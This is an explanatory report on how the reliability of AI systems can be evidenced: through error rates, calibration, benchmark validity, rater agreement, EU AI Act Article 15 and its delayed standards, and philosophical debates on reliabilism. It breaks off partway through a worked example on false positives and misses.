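# What Counts as Evidence That an AI System Is Reliable: Error Rates, Calibration, Testing, Monitoring and Incident Data

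## What do AI ethics frameworks ask for when they require reliability?

In engineering, reliability is an item's ability to do what its users require, without failing, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Engineers have long measured it for pumps, aircraft parts and telephone exchanges. Since about 2019, governments and international bodies have also demanded it of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These include predictive models, which might score a loan applicant or read an X-ray; language models, which answer in text; and AI agents, which carry out a task by taking a series of steps in other software.

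Developers and regulators can use several measures as evidence that a system is reliable. The simplest is an error rate, the share of cases that the system gets wrong. Calibration scores compare a system's stated confidence with how often it is right. Testers can also run the same task many times, or alter the inputs, to see whether the results stay consistent. Once a system is in use, its operators can monitor it and collect reports of incidents, events in which its operation caused harm or nearly did. Each of these measures is narrower than reliability, and the documents that require reliability rarely specify which measure would be acceptable or what result would be good enough.

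### Principles without legal force

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, published its non-binding Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. One of the guidelines' seven requirements is technical robustness and safety, which includes accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. The group called a system reliable if it works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations, and reproducible if an experiment with it shows the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions. In a checklist at the end, the group asked developers whether they have methods for verifying reliability and reproducibility, and whether they test and monitor the system against its goals. Developers choose the methods and the pass mark. The group was slightly more specific about accuracy, saying that a system that cannot avoid occasional errors should be able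 to indicate how likely they are.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI principles a month later and revised them in 2024. They are a recommendation to governments, with political weight but no legal force. Under the principle on robustness, security and safety, AI systems should function appropriately throughout their lifecycle, in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse and in other adverse conditions. This describes the conditions more carefully than the expert group did, but it gives no way to measure whether a system functions "appropriately". The closest the principles come to evidence is traceability, meaning records of datasets, processes and decisions that let someone analyse a system's outputs afterwards.

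UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It is not binding either, though states are supposed to report on how they have implemented it. Its ten principles do not include reliability, and the closest is safety and security, which concerns unwanted harm and vulnerability to attack. UNESCO went further than the OECD on testing. If a system may put human rights at risk, its developers should test it broadly before release, in real-world conditions if necessary, as part of an ethical impact assessment.

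*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a fuller account of evidence. NIST treats being "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the basis for its other characteristics, such as safety and fairness. It says developers should pair accuracy measurements with realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, and document how they tested. The measures should include false positive and false negative rates (false alarms and misses), take account of how people and the system work together, and hold beyond the training conditions. Once a system is in use, NIST says, its reliability is usually assessed through ongoing testing or monitoring. NIST sets no thresholds and leaves both these and the choice of metrics to human judgement.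 It is now revising this first version of the framework.

### The four parts of the definition

NIST defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given period and under given conditions, a definition it takes from the international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. The definition has four parts, and evidence for one may not support the others. Suppose a hospital buys software that reads chest X-rays and moves scans with suspected collapsed lungs to the top of the radiologist's queue.

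To judge whether a system *performs as required*, someone must first write down the requirement. The hospital might require the software to flag collapsed lungs, or it might require that patients with a collapsed lung see a doctor sooner. A set of labelled images is enough to test the first requirement, but testing the second requires timing data from the hospital itself. NIST uses the ISO term *validation* for confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use.

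Checking whether a system performs *without failure* requires defining failure and then counting failures. A missed collapsed lung is plainly a failure. A false alarm, a crash, or a correct flag that arrives an hour late may also be one. NIST adds that measurement should take into account that some types of failure cause greater harm than others, so a simple total can mislead.

Taken literally, "without failure" is also a very strict condition. Engineers express it as a probability. If T is the time until the first failure under the stated conditions, then reliability over a period t is

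R(t) = P(T > t),

the probability that no failure happens within that period. Suppose that the software handles 1,000 images a day, that it gets 99.9% of them right, that errors are independent of one another and that every error counts as a failure. The probability of a day without failure is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. For a week it is below one in a thousand. A system with an excellent accuracy score can thus be almost certain to fail within days, and a usable requirement has to state how many failures of which kind the hospital will tolerate.

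The phrase *for a given time interval* means that test results need dates. A score from March is evidence about the software in March, and it applies to the following year only if nothing relevant changes, such as the software, the scanners or the patients. NIST allows the interval to be the system's entire lifetime, which no test before release can cover.

A claim that a system is reliable *under given conditions* needs a description of those conditions and some reason to think that the test cases resemble them. If the developer tested the system on images from one make of scanner and the hospital uses another, the result may still hold at the hospital, but that needs separate evidence.

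### Accuracy, robustness and safety

The frameworks often mention reliability together with three other properties. NIST takes its definitions of all four from the same ISO specification, but a system can easily have some of these properties and lack others. The examples in the table are invented.

| Property | Meaning in the NIST framework | A system that has the property and is still unreliable |
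|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Closeness of results to the true values, or to values that people accept as true | An X-ray reader that scores 97% on its test set but crashes twice a day |
| Robustness | Maintaining the same level of performance in a variety of circumstances | A translation tool that garbles one leaflet in five, in every hospital and every language |
| Safety | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | A delivery robot that stops harmlessly at every second kerb and never arrives |

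In measurement, accuracy usually means the share of outputs that are correct, but EU law uses it more broadly for how well a system performs its intended task. Robustness causes more confusion, because what the expert group called reliability in 2019, working properly across a range of inputs and situations, is close to what ISO and NIST call robustness. The definition NIST uses refers to "a variety of circumstances". According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on neural networks that the EU has adopted refers to *any* circumstances. This difference matters because a developer can test a system in a variety of circumstances but not in all of them.

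Reliability in the ISO sense is narrower than robustness in one respect, because it covers only the stated conditions. NIST wants robustness to extend to uses that nobody initially anticipated, and to include limiting harm to people in unexpected settings. NIST also notes that accuracy and robustness can be in tension, so evidence that a developer has improved one is not evidence about the other.

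### Outputs and systems

Reliability can refer to a model's individual outputs or to the whole system in which the model is used. *Output-level evidence* concerns single answers, predictions or actions, such as whether the model flagged an X-ray correctly or whether its answer to a question was true. *System-level evidence* concerns the results of the model together with the surrounding software, its users, the checks on its work and the setting.

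Most published figures about AI are output-level evidence, but most of the requirements above concern systems. NIST describes all its characteristics of trustworthiness as attributes of socio-technical systems, meaning arrangements of people and technology, and says that accuracy measures should consider human–AI teaming. If radiologists switch off the X-ray software's alerts because there are too many, its correct flags don't help patients. If a second reader catches most of the software's misses, the hospital may do well with a mediocre model. An agent that books the wrong operating theatre and then corrects the booking has taken a wrong action but still reached the right result.

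Output-level evidence is much easier to collect, since a developer can gather thousands of cases without involving any users. But it is relevant to a system-level requirement only when combined with some explanation of what happens between the output and the result.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Of the five texts, only the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is binding. Its Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, which are broadly those in regulated products such as medical devices or machinery (Annex I) and those for sensitive uses in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement (Annex III). Article 15 does not apply to a chatbot that suggests recipes.

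The Act divides duties between two main roles. The *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in its work. In the example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The provider is responsible for complying with Article 15, although much of what affects a system's reliability happens at the deployer's premises.

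Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance in those respects throughout a system's lifecycle, but it does not mention reliability by name. These requirements cover much of the ISO definition of reliability. The lifecycle is the time interval, and the intended purpose, which the provider specifies, supplies the conditions and the required function. What counts as a failure, and how many failures are too many, depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

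Article 15 gives no figure for this. Tamponi and colleagues call its provisions vague because they set general objectives without parameters, metrics or thresholds of acceptability. Other articles of the Act add some detail. Under Article 8, providers must meet the requirements in light of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Under Article 9, they must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand to suit the intended purpose. The law therefore requires a number, but the provider picks it. An authority that disagrees would have to argue that the number was not appropriate, and the text of Article 15 offers little basis for that argument.

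The Act can reasonably leave the number out, because it covers both exam grading and surgical equipment, and no single error rate would make sense for both. The choice of metric also depends on which errors people mind most, which is a value judgement. Tamponi and colleagues similarly argue that a claim of robustness has little content until somebody specifies which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances it has to withstand ("robustness to what"). The disturbances might be a change in scanner model, radiation dose or patient size for a system that analyses medical scans, or typing errors for a text classifier. A general law can hardly list them all. This explains why the Act sets no threshold, but not where else to find one.

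In Article 15, "consistently" refers to the level of performance over the lifecycle, whereas in testing, consistency usually means getting the same outcome when someone runs the same task again. A language model could stay 95% correct for three years and still answer the same question differently on two runs in one day. To show consistency over the lifecycle, a provider needs measurements from several points in time, which is one reason the Act also includes monitoring and incident-reporting duties after a product goes on sale.

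The most concrete duty in Article 15 is that providers must declare the system's accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds that the instructions must also cover robustness and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy or robustness. A deployer can then compare the declared figures with its own experience. A hospital whose software misses twice as many collapsed lungs as the instructions state has grounds for a complaint, but the comparison is fair only if the hospital knows which patients and images produced the declared figure. NIST wants details of the test method to accompany every accuracy measurement. Under the AI Act, the full test reports belong in the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities and need not give to the hospital.

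The article's remaining paragraphs require high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from contact with people or other systems. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. Systems that keep learning after release need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs, and all high-risk systems need protection against attack. These requirements cover more than single outputs. An accuracy score doesn't show whether a backup works, and the natural evidence is a trial in which testers make the main system fail and observe what happens.

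Article 15 does not take effect until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems in the regulated products of Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Its recitals list the late preparation of technical standards among the difficulties that made compliance more burdensome than expected.

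### The missing European standards

Lawmakers expected the detail to come from those standards. In EU product law, a statute sets out essential requirements. At the European Commission's request, European standards bodies then write *harmonised standards* that turn those requirements into technical specifications. Providers do not have to follow these standards, but those who do receive a *presumption of conformity*. The European Commission explains that once the Official Journal of the EU has published a reference to a standard, authorities presume that a product which complies with it meets the legal requirements. An authority that wants to show otherwise then bears the burden of proof.

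The presumption is a legal rule about who has to prove what. It is only as informative about reliability as the standard behind it, and it applies only to the requirements that standard covers. A provider without a standard to follow can still comply with Article 15, but has to justify its metrics and thresholds itself.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, listing accuracy and robustness separately. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that they missed the initial deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional the package of measures the two bodies adopted in October 2025, which included a small drafting group for six of the most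 delayed drafts. They aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

The original plan was to cover accuracy and robustness in a single document, part 2 of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), in February 2026 a revised draft was about to go to the Commission ahead of a public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. By July the committee had rearranged the series. The list of major standards in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, has part 2 on transparency, part 3 on human oversight, and no part on accuracy or robustness. Both subjects came back as new projects on 4 August 2026. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the project register of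 the German standards body DIN, gives that starting date for part 4, on accuracy, and DIN's entry for part 5, on robustness, gives the same date. Neither entry lists a draft.

DIN's register still lists part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027. Despite that title, the draft is very probably the transparency standard. The entry's abstract describes a standard on transparency, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives transparency as the title of part 2.

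EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the only harmonised standard for the AI Act to have completed the whole process so far. It supports Article 17, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). A quality management system is a set of procedures within a company, so following the standard is evidence that a provider organises its work properly, but it creates no presumption about how accurate the product is. The other standards were still in development as of October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, so no provider could yet rely on a presumption of conformity for Article 15.

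EN 18286 took eight and a half months to go from the end of its public enquiry to legal effect. ETUC reported that the enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and without the necessary approval. CEN and CENELEC had published the standard by July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its reference in the Official Journal, which gave it legal effect, to 14 October. At the same speed, an accuracy standard would have to finish its enquiry by about mid-March 2027 to be in place when Article 15 first applies.

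Even then, the standard may not set a numerical threshold for accuracy. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, written soon after the Act's adoption, the Commission's Joint Research Centre warned that it may not be possible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It expected the standards instead to provide criteria for selecting metrics and thresholds, methods for measuring accuracy reliably, and rules for documenting the evidence. More specific standards for language processing and computer vision would add detail. The scope that StandICT.eu gives for part 4 fits this expectation, since it covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy without being specific to any sector.

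Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards of this kind are enough. They fear that providers will have to interpret too much themselves and that the results will be arbitrary. They propose a second layer of standards for particular domains, and a shared repository of tests and benchmarks that providers could add to. The Joint Research Centre would presumably reply that a provider cannot choose any threshold it likes if it has to justify the choice against explicit criteria, but this depends on how explicit the criteria turn out to be. Until the drafts appear, a provider preparing for December 2027 has to choose its own metrics and thresholds and be ready to defend them.

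## When does a measurement count as valid evidence of reliability?

A provider that has to defend its own metrics faces a problem similar to one that psychologists and exam designers have worked on since the 1950s. They too measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or mathematical ability. Their central idea is *validity*, which is how well the evidence supports what people conclude from a score.

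### From a score to a claim

In measurement theory, validity is a property of the inference from a score to a claim, although people often speak of it as a property of the test. The same score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. If a hospital's X-ray software finds 97% of the collapsed lungs in a set of 5,000 labelled scans, this is good evidence that it would do about as well on more scans of the same kind. It is weaker evidence about scans from another hospital, and almost no evidence that patients will see a doctor sooner.

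Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl laid the foundations of this theory in 1955. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes their view that construct validation applies "whenever a test is to be interpreted as a measure of some attribute" that has no agreed procedure for measuring it directly. Such an attribute is a *construct*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures it. In 1989 Samuel Messick extended the theory to decisions, so that anyone who acts on a score needs evidence for the action as well as the interpretation. Michael Kane later turned the theory into a method in which evaluators list every step from the raw answers to the final claim and look for evidence to support each one. For the X-ray software, the steps go from individual flags to a score on these 5,000 scans, then to all similar scans, to the hospital's patients, and finally to the decision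 to rely on the software.

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this thinking to AI in 2021. Caban (2026) reports in *Measurement Without Validity* that they showed fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated target. In later work, summarised by Branford and Kraft, Wallach and other colleagues described how people start from a loose *background concept*, such as "reliable", which means different things to different users. Someone has to turn it into a *systematised concept*, an explicit definition for a given purpose, before anyone can build an instrument and collect measurements. For example, the AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" is still a background concept, which could be systematised as "flags at least 95% of collapsed lungs on adult scans from this hospital's machines".

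Two other kinds of validity matter for AI. *Internal validity* is the degree to which a result arises for the reason the testers give, rather than from a flaw in the test. Suppose many of the scans showing collapsed lungs also show the drain that doctors insert to treat them. Software that had learned to spot drains would score well but miss untreated patients, who most need to be diagnosed. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds for people, places, times and uses other than those tested.

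All of this is separate from *measurement reliability*, the degree to which a measuring procedure gives the same result when repeated. Measurement reliability does not show whether the AI system itself is reliable. For example, a fixed test with an automatic scoring rule can have high measurement reliability while giving an unreliable system the same low score every time. A dependable system's scores can also be erratic if the people grading it disagree.

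### Four questions to put to any measure

For a reliability requirement, these ideas come down to four questions.

| Question | What it checks | How the 97% score could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the property required? | Construct and internal validity | The requirement concerns waiting times, or the software detects drains |
| Is the estimate precise? | Chance in the choice of cases, and measurement reliability | Only 100 of the 5,000 scans show a collapsed lung, or the radiologists who labelled them disagreed |
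| Does it carry over to the use? | External validity | The hospital has different scanners or younger patients |
| Does it cover the whole system? | Whether evidence about outputs is also evidence about results | Staff have switched off the alerts |

A strong answer to one question does not make up for a weak answer to another. Caban expresses this by multiplying the shares of valid signal that each part of an evaluation keeps. If an evaluation of an AI agent keeps 70% in its choice of tasks, 80% in its simulated users and 75% in its scoring, it keeps 42% overall. These percentages are illustrative, and Caban presents the formula as a conceptual bound. Nobody can yet quantify the scoring factor for the agent benchmarks Caban examined.

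### Do benchmarks measure the right property?

Much of the published evidence about language models comes from *benchmarks*, which are sets of test items with a scoring rule. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked the construct validity of 56 benchmarks, using answers from 53 models. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its creators set out to measure. Seventeen covered four capabilities, including reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered seven safety concepts, including bias and the refusal of harmful requests. Reliability was not among the concepts, but anyone with several reliability benchmarks could use the same method to compare them.

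Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended heavily on output format. They then applied two tests adapted from psychology to the remaining 48. The convergence test checks whether benchmarks for the same concept rank the models similarly, and the discrimination test checks whether benchmarks for different concepts rank them less similarly. (For confidence scores, discrimination means how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.) They measured similarity with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

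Benchmarks for the same capability ranked models similarly but, except for summarisation, did not distinguish one capability from another. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks, for example, resembled rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as much as they resembled one another. Among safety benchmarks for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks for the same concept were often close to zero or negative, so a developer could look good or bad on "bias" depending on which benchmark it chose. The scoring method also strongly affected rankings. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, those that use a language model to grade free-text answers produced similar rankings. Once the researchers allowed for this, measuring the same concept no longer predicted similar rankings.

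The clearest case is BBQ, a test of social bias. One item describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks the man may be biased, or it may just have poor reading comprehension. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model, so the result they present as evidence of fairness may largely reflect reading comprehension.

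Neither test settles whether a benchmark is valid. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts, in which case good benchmarks for different parts would not converge. Failure to discriminate is also ambiguous, because larger models tend to be better at most things, and the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Scores on benchmarks that measure different things could therefore correlate because of model size, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for general ability. Their finding about BBQ is more convincing than the overall pattern because the content of the items provides an independent reason to expect it.

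Few benchmark creators look for this kind of evidence. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, though almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and even a suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions could count. About 35% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because a second look at 46 of the papers gave an agreement score of only 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce.

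Outsiders can seldom check whether a measurement is valid, because developers usually publish an average score without the answers behind it. Nobody can tell from an average whether a model improved because it became more capable, because the test items leaked into its training data or because some items are faulty. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing every item, answer and score, and provides a public archive of 10.7 million answers from 444 models.

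### Precision and agreement between raters

Any score is partly due to chance, because a different set of test cases would have given a slightly different score. Yet only 16% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Leaving these out matters most when the leading models have similar scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning they hardly separated the best models any more. A half-point difference between two models on such a benchmark may well be due to chance.

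Scoring is another source of imprecision. Many outputs have no answer key, so people have to judge them. Researchers often report how well the judges agree as an *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC):

ICC = V(items) / [V(items) + V(raters) + V(error)].

V(items) is the variance from real differences between the outputs, V(raters) is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, and V(error) is the remaining variance. An ICC of 1 means the ratings depend only on the outputs. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

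*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much lower agreement among psychiatrists. Four language models answered invented messages from people with mental health problems, and three certified psychiatrists rated the 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and likelihood of harm. The psychiatrists had detailed written criteria and had practised together for 90 minutes. The intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on the factor. Across all factors it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the answers.

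The usual remedy is to average several raters. If a single rater has reliability ICC, the average of k raters has

ICC(k) = k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC].

For three psychiatrists this gives 0.525, the figure that Jafari and colleagues report, and for eleven it gives just above 0.8. But a stable average is useful only if the raters are judging the same thing. On the factor for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. In an interview, this psychiatrist explained that an answer earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the answer did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. When that colleague gave an answer a 4, the stricter psychiatrist gave it a 2 in 96% of cases, and the average of 3 reflects neither standard. The psychiatrists disagreed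 about what the model ought to do, so someone has to decide which behaviour the requirement calls for before adding more raters.

The study had only three raters, so it shows that trained experts can disagree this badly, but not how often they do. Some of the low figures may also be due to the statistic used, because an ICC compares disagreement with the spread between items and can be low simply because the items are much alike. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes a similar effect with another agreement statistic. That statistic was negative for four models that never left the lowest stage of a scale, even though the raters agreed about those models more than about any others. This effect cannot fully explain the psychiatrists' low figures, because the most lenient and the strictest of them gave the same score only a third of the time.

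Raters can agree much more when the question is narrower. In the study of delusions, four raters judged what stage each model had reached in recognising the problem, with an ICC of 0.82. But when clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) rated the safety of chatbots' replies, their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". A safety score built on ratings like these may depend on who was on the panel.

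Raters may also agree about which system is better without agreeing on how good it is. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) used language models as judges. On empathy and helpfulness, their rankings agreed well (ICCs of 0.73 to 0.91) but their scores agreed less (0.29 to 0.74), and on safety both kinds of agreement were poor. A hospital choosing between two products needs only a ranking, but checking whether a product meets a required threshold depends on the score itself.

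Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. For scores used to decide whether to deploy a system, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to the ICC. Even perfect agreement would not establish validity. Caban cites a benchmark for booking airline tickets on which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. That benchmark could give the same 38% on every run and still not measure how well the agent books tickets.

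### From the test to the use

Even a precise measurement of the right property covers only the cases in the test. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) notes that a model's reliability in use is often lower than its accuracy on a curated test set. Some of the gap comes from distribution shift, when the cases in use differ from those in the test, but a test's design can also create a gap from the start. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and that 27% relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get. Their example is a mathematics exam written for students without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it does not predict how well the model will handle larger numbers.

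Tests of AI agents often use a second language model to play the customer. Caban describes a study that compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on online shopping tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated the agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Speakers of African American Vernacular English had lower success rates than speakers of Standard American English, and the simulations were also less accurate at predicting results for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A provider could therefore run thousands of simulated conversations and get a precise success rate that is wrong for the people who will use the product.

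Benchmarks are weakest as evidence about a whole system. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 studies critical of benchmarking for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They expect benchmarks to play a significant role in showing compliance with Article 15, but they criticise the habit of testing a model once and by itself, when in practice it interacts with people and other software. Adding more items to a benchmark doesn't help with this, because the result is still evidence only about the model's outputs.

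### Can a track record justify relying on a system nobody can explain?

All four questions can be answered without knowing how a system works inside. This helps with large neural networks, because nobody can follow all the calculations behind an output. Philosophers call a process *epistemically opaque* to people who do not know every step that matters for justifying its result. They disagree about whether good results are enough to make up for this opacity.

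Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that people can be justified in relying on an opaque process. Their theory, *computational reliabilism*, builds on Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to an espresso machine. Getting a good cup from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, unlike getting a lucky cup from a bad one. The drinker doesn't need to understand how either machine works. Durán and Formanek apply this idea to scientific simulations, arguing that researchers are justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it.

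The researchers still have to find out whether the simulation is reliable, and for this Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements of the real world;
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models have in common;
- the history of earlier successes and failures;
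- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic.

A track record is thus only one of four sources. Each source must itself be reliable, and Durán and Formanek concede that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

Durán and Jongsma applied computational reliabilism to medical AI in 2021. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, doubts that the theory is adequate for this, partly because an artefact's reliability may depend on internal features that the theory leaves out. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning in general and argues that reliability is more than a track record. His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photos to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. It scored 0.954 on AUC, the probability that a classifier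 ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Durán reads this as being right about 95% of the time, but that is a different measure. He still considers the network unreliable, because facial features alone don't justify believing that someone is a criminal. A simpler reason for the same conclusion is that the test lacks construct validity. Its labels recorded who had a conviction or was wanted by the police, which depends on policing as well as conduct, so even a perfect score would not measure criminality.

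A deeper objection is that a success rate depends on which cases go into it. Suppose the X-ray software is right on 9,500 of 10,000 scans, or 95%. It is right on 97% of the 9,000 scans from fixed machines and 77% of the 1,000 from portable machines at the bedside. The bedside scans include 100 of children, and it gets half of those right. When a doctor looks at its output for a child at the bedside, 95%, 77% and 50% are all correct success rates, because the scan belongs to all three groups: all scans, bedside scans and bedside scans of children.

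Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in 1949, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes. In the theory of justification, it is known as the generality problem. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that reliabilists have to say which type of process they mean before they can call it reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) applies the point to medicine. If a hospital follows whichever is more reliable when a doctor and an AI system disagree, as a reliabilist might suggest, its choice can depend on which cases it counts, because the doctor may have the better record overall and the system the better record for the patient's age group.

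One reply is to let statistics choose the class, by dividing the cases for as long as a further division changes the success rate. Dutant and Olsson, in *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that this either gives no definite answer or makes reliability trivial. Some feature will always separate the correct outputs from the wrong ones, and once the cases are divided by that feature, each class is 100% or 0% reliable, so "reliable" just means "correct this time". Another reply is to count only cases with similar inputs and similar outputs. This gives sensible results for the child at the bedside, but somebody has to decide how similar the cases must be. Durán prefers to define reliability as a tendency to produce true outputs over an "appropriate range of cases", a phrase from the philosopher William Alston, but somebody still has to decide which cases are appropriate.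 *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* denies that there is a problem. On its account people construct probabilities, so there is no single true figure for the child's scan for the doctor to find.

The problem is smaller for a reliability requirement than for a general theory of justification, because the person who writes the requirement can name the class. The ISO definition's phrase "under given conditions" requires them to do so. But a narrower class, while more relevant to the next patient, contains fewer cases. The 50% figure for children comes from 100 scans, so chance alone could move it by about ten percentage points either way. A provider that publishes only the overall 95% gives a more precise but less relevant figure, and hides that the software does no better than guessing on children's scans.

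Paul Humphreys has raised a different objection, about rare but grave errors. Suppose the police use software to recognise suspects, and it is almost always right. If it then places an innocent person at a crime scene, Humphreys argues, people have grounds to stop calling it reliable, even though its success rate has hardly changed. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such errors happen when an indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996 because software reused from Ariane 4 converted a velocity value to a number format too small to hold it. The software had worked on the older rocket, but nobody had adequately checked that it suited the new one's flight path.

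After a failure, people can nearly always name a check that somebody should have made, so this reply helps only when they can identify the missing check beforehand. A hospital can avoid part of the dispute by setting a separate, much stricter limit for the failures it fears most, such as the software leaving a large collapsed lung at the bottom of the queue.

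## What does an error rate show, and how many test cases does it take?

A single error rate adds up mistakes of every kind and divides by the number of cases. A hospital that sets a stricter limit for the failures it fears most therefore has to count those failures separately. A test with few cases is weak evidence that serious failures are rare, even if the system makes no mistakes on it.

### False alarms and misses

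*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) opens with an app whose makers claimed that it detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well. The news headline cited in the paper describes the figure as accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which may mean the share of the app's all-clears that are correct. That program would do just as well on this measure.

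Suppose that an app checks 10,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas. It can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a harmless mole that it flags, and a *false negative* is a melanoma that it misses. With TP for the melanomas it correctly flags, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives, the usual measures are:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

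Precision is the share of flagged moles that are melanomas, and recall is the share of melanomas that the app flags. The F1 score, the most common *F-score*, combines the two and is low if either is low. Balanced accuracy averages recall and the share of harmless moles that the app clears. The table compares three invented detectors on the same 10,000 moles.

| | Always "no" | Cautious detector | Strict detector |
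|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found (of 20) | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| False positives (of 9,980) | 0 | 499 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
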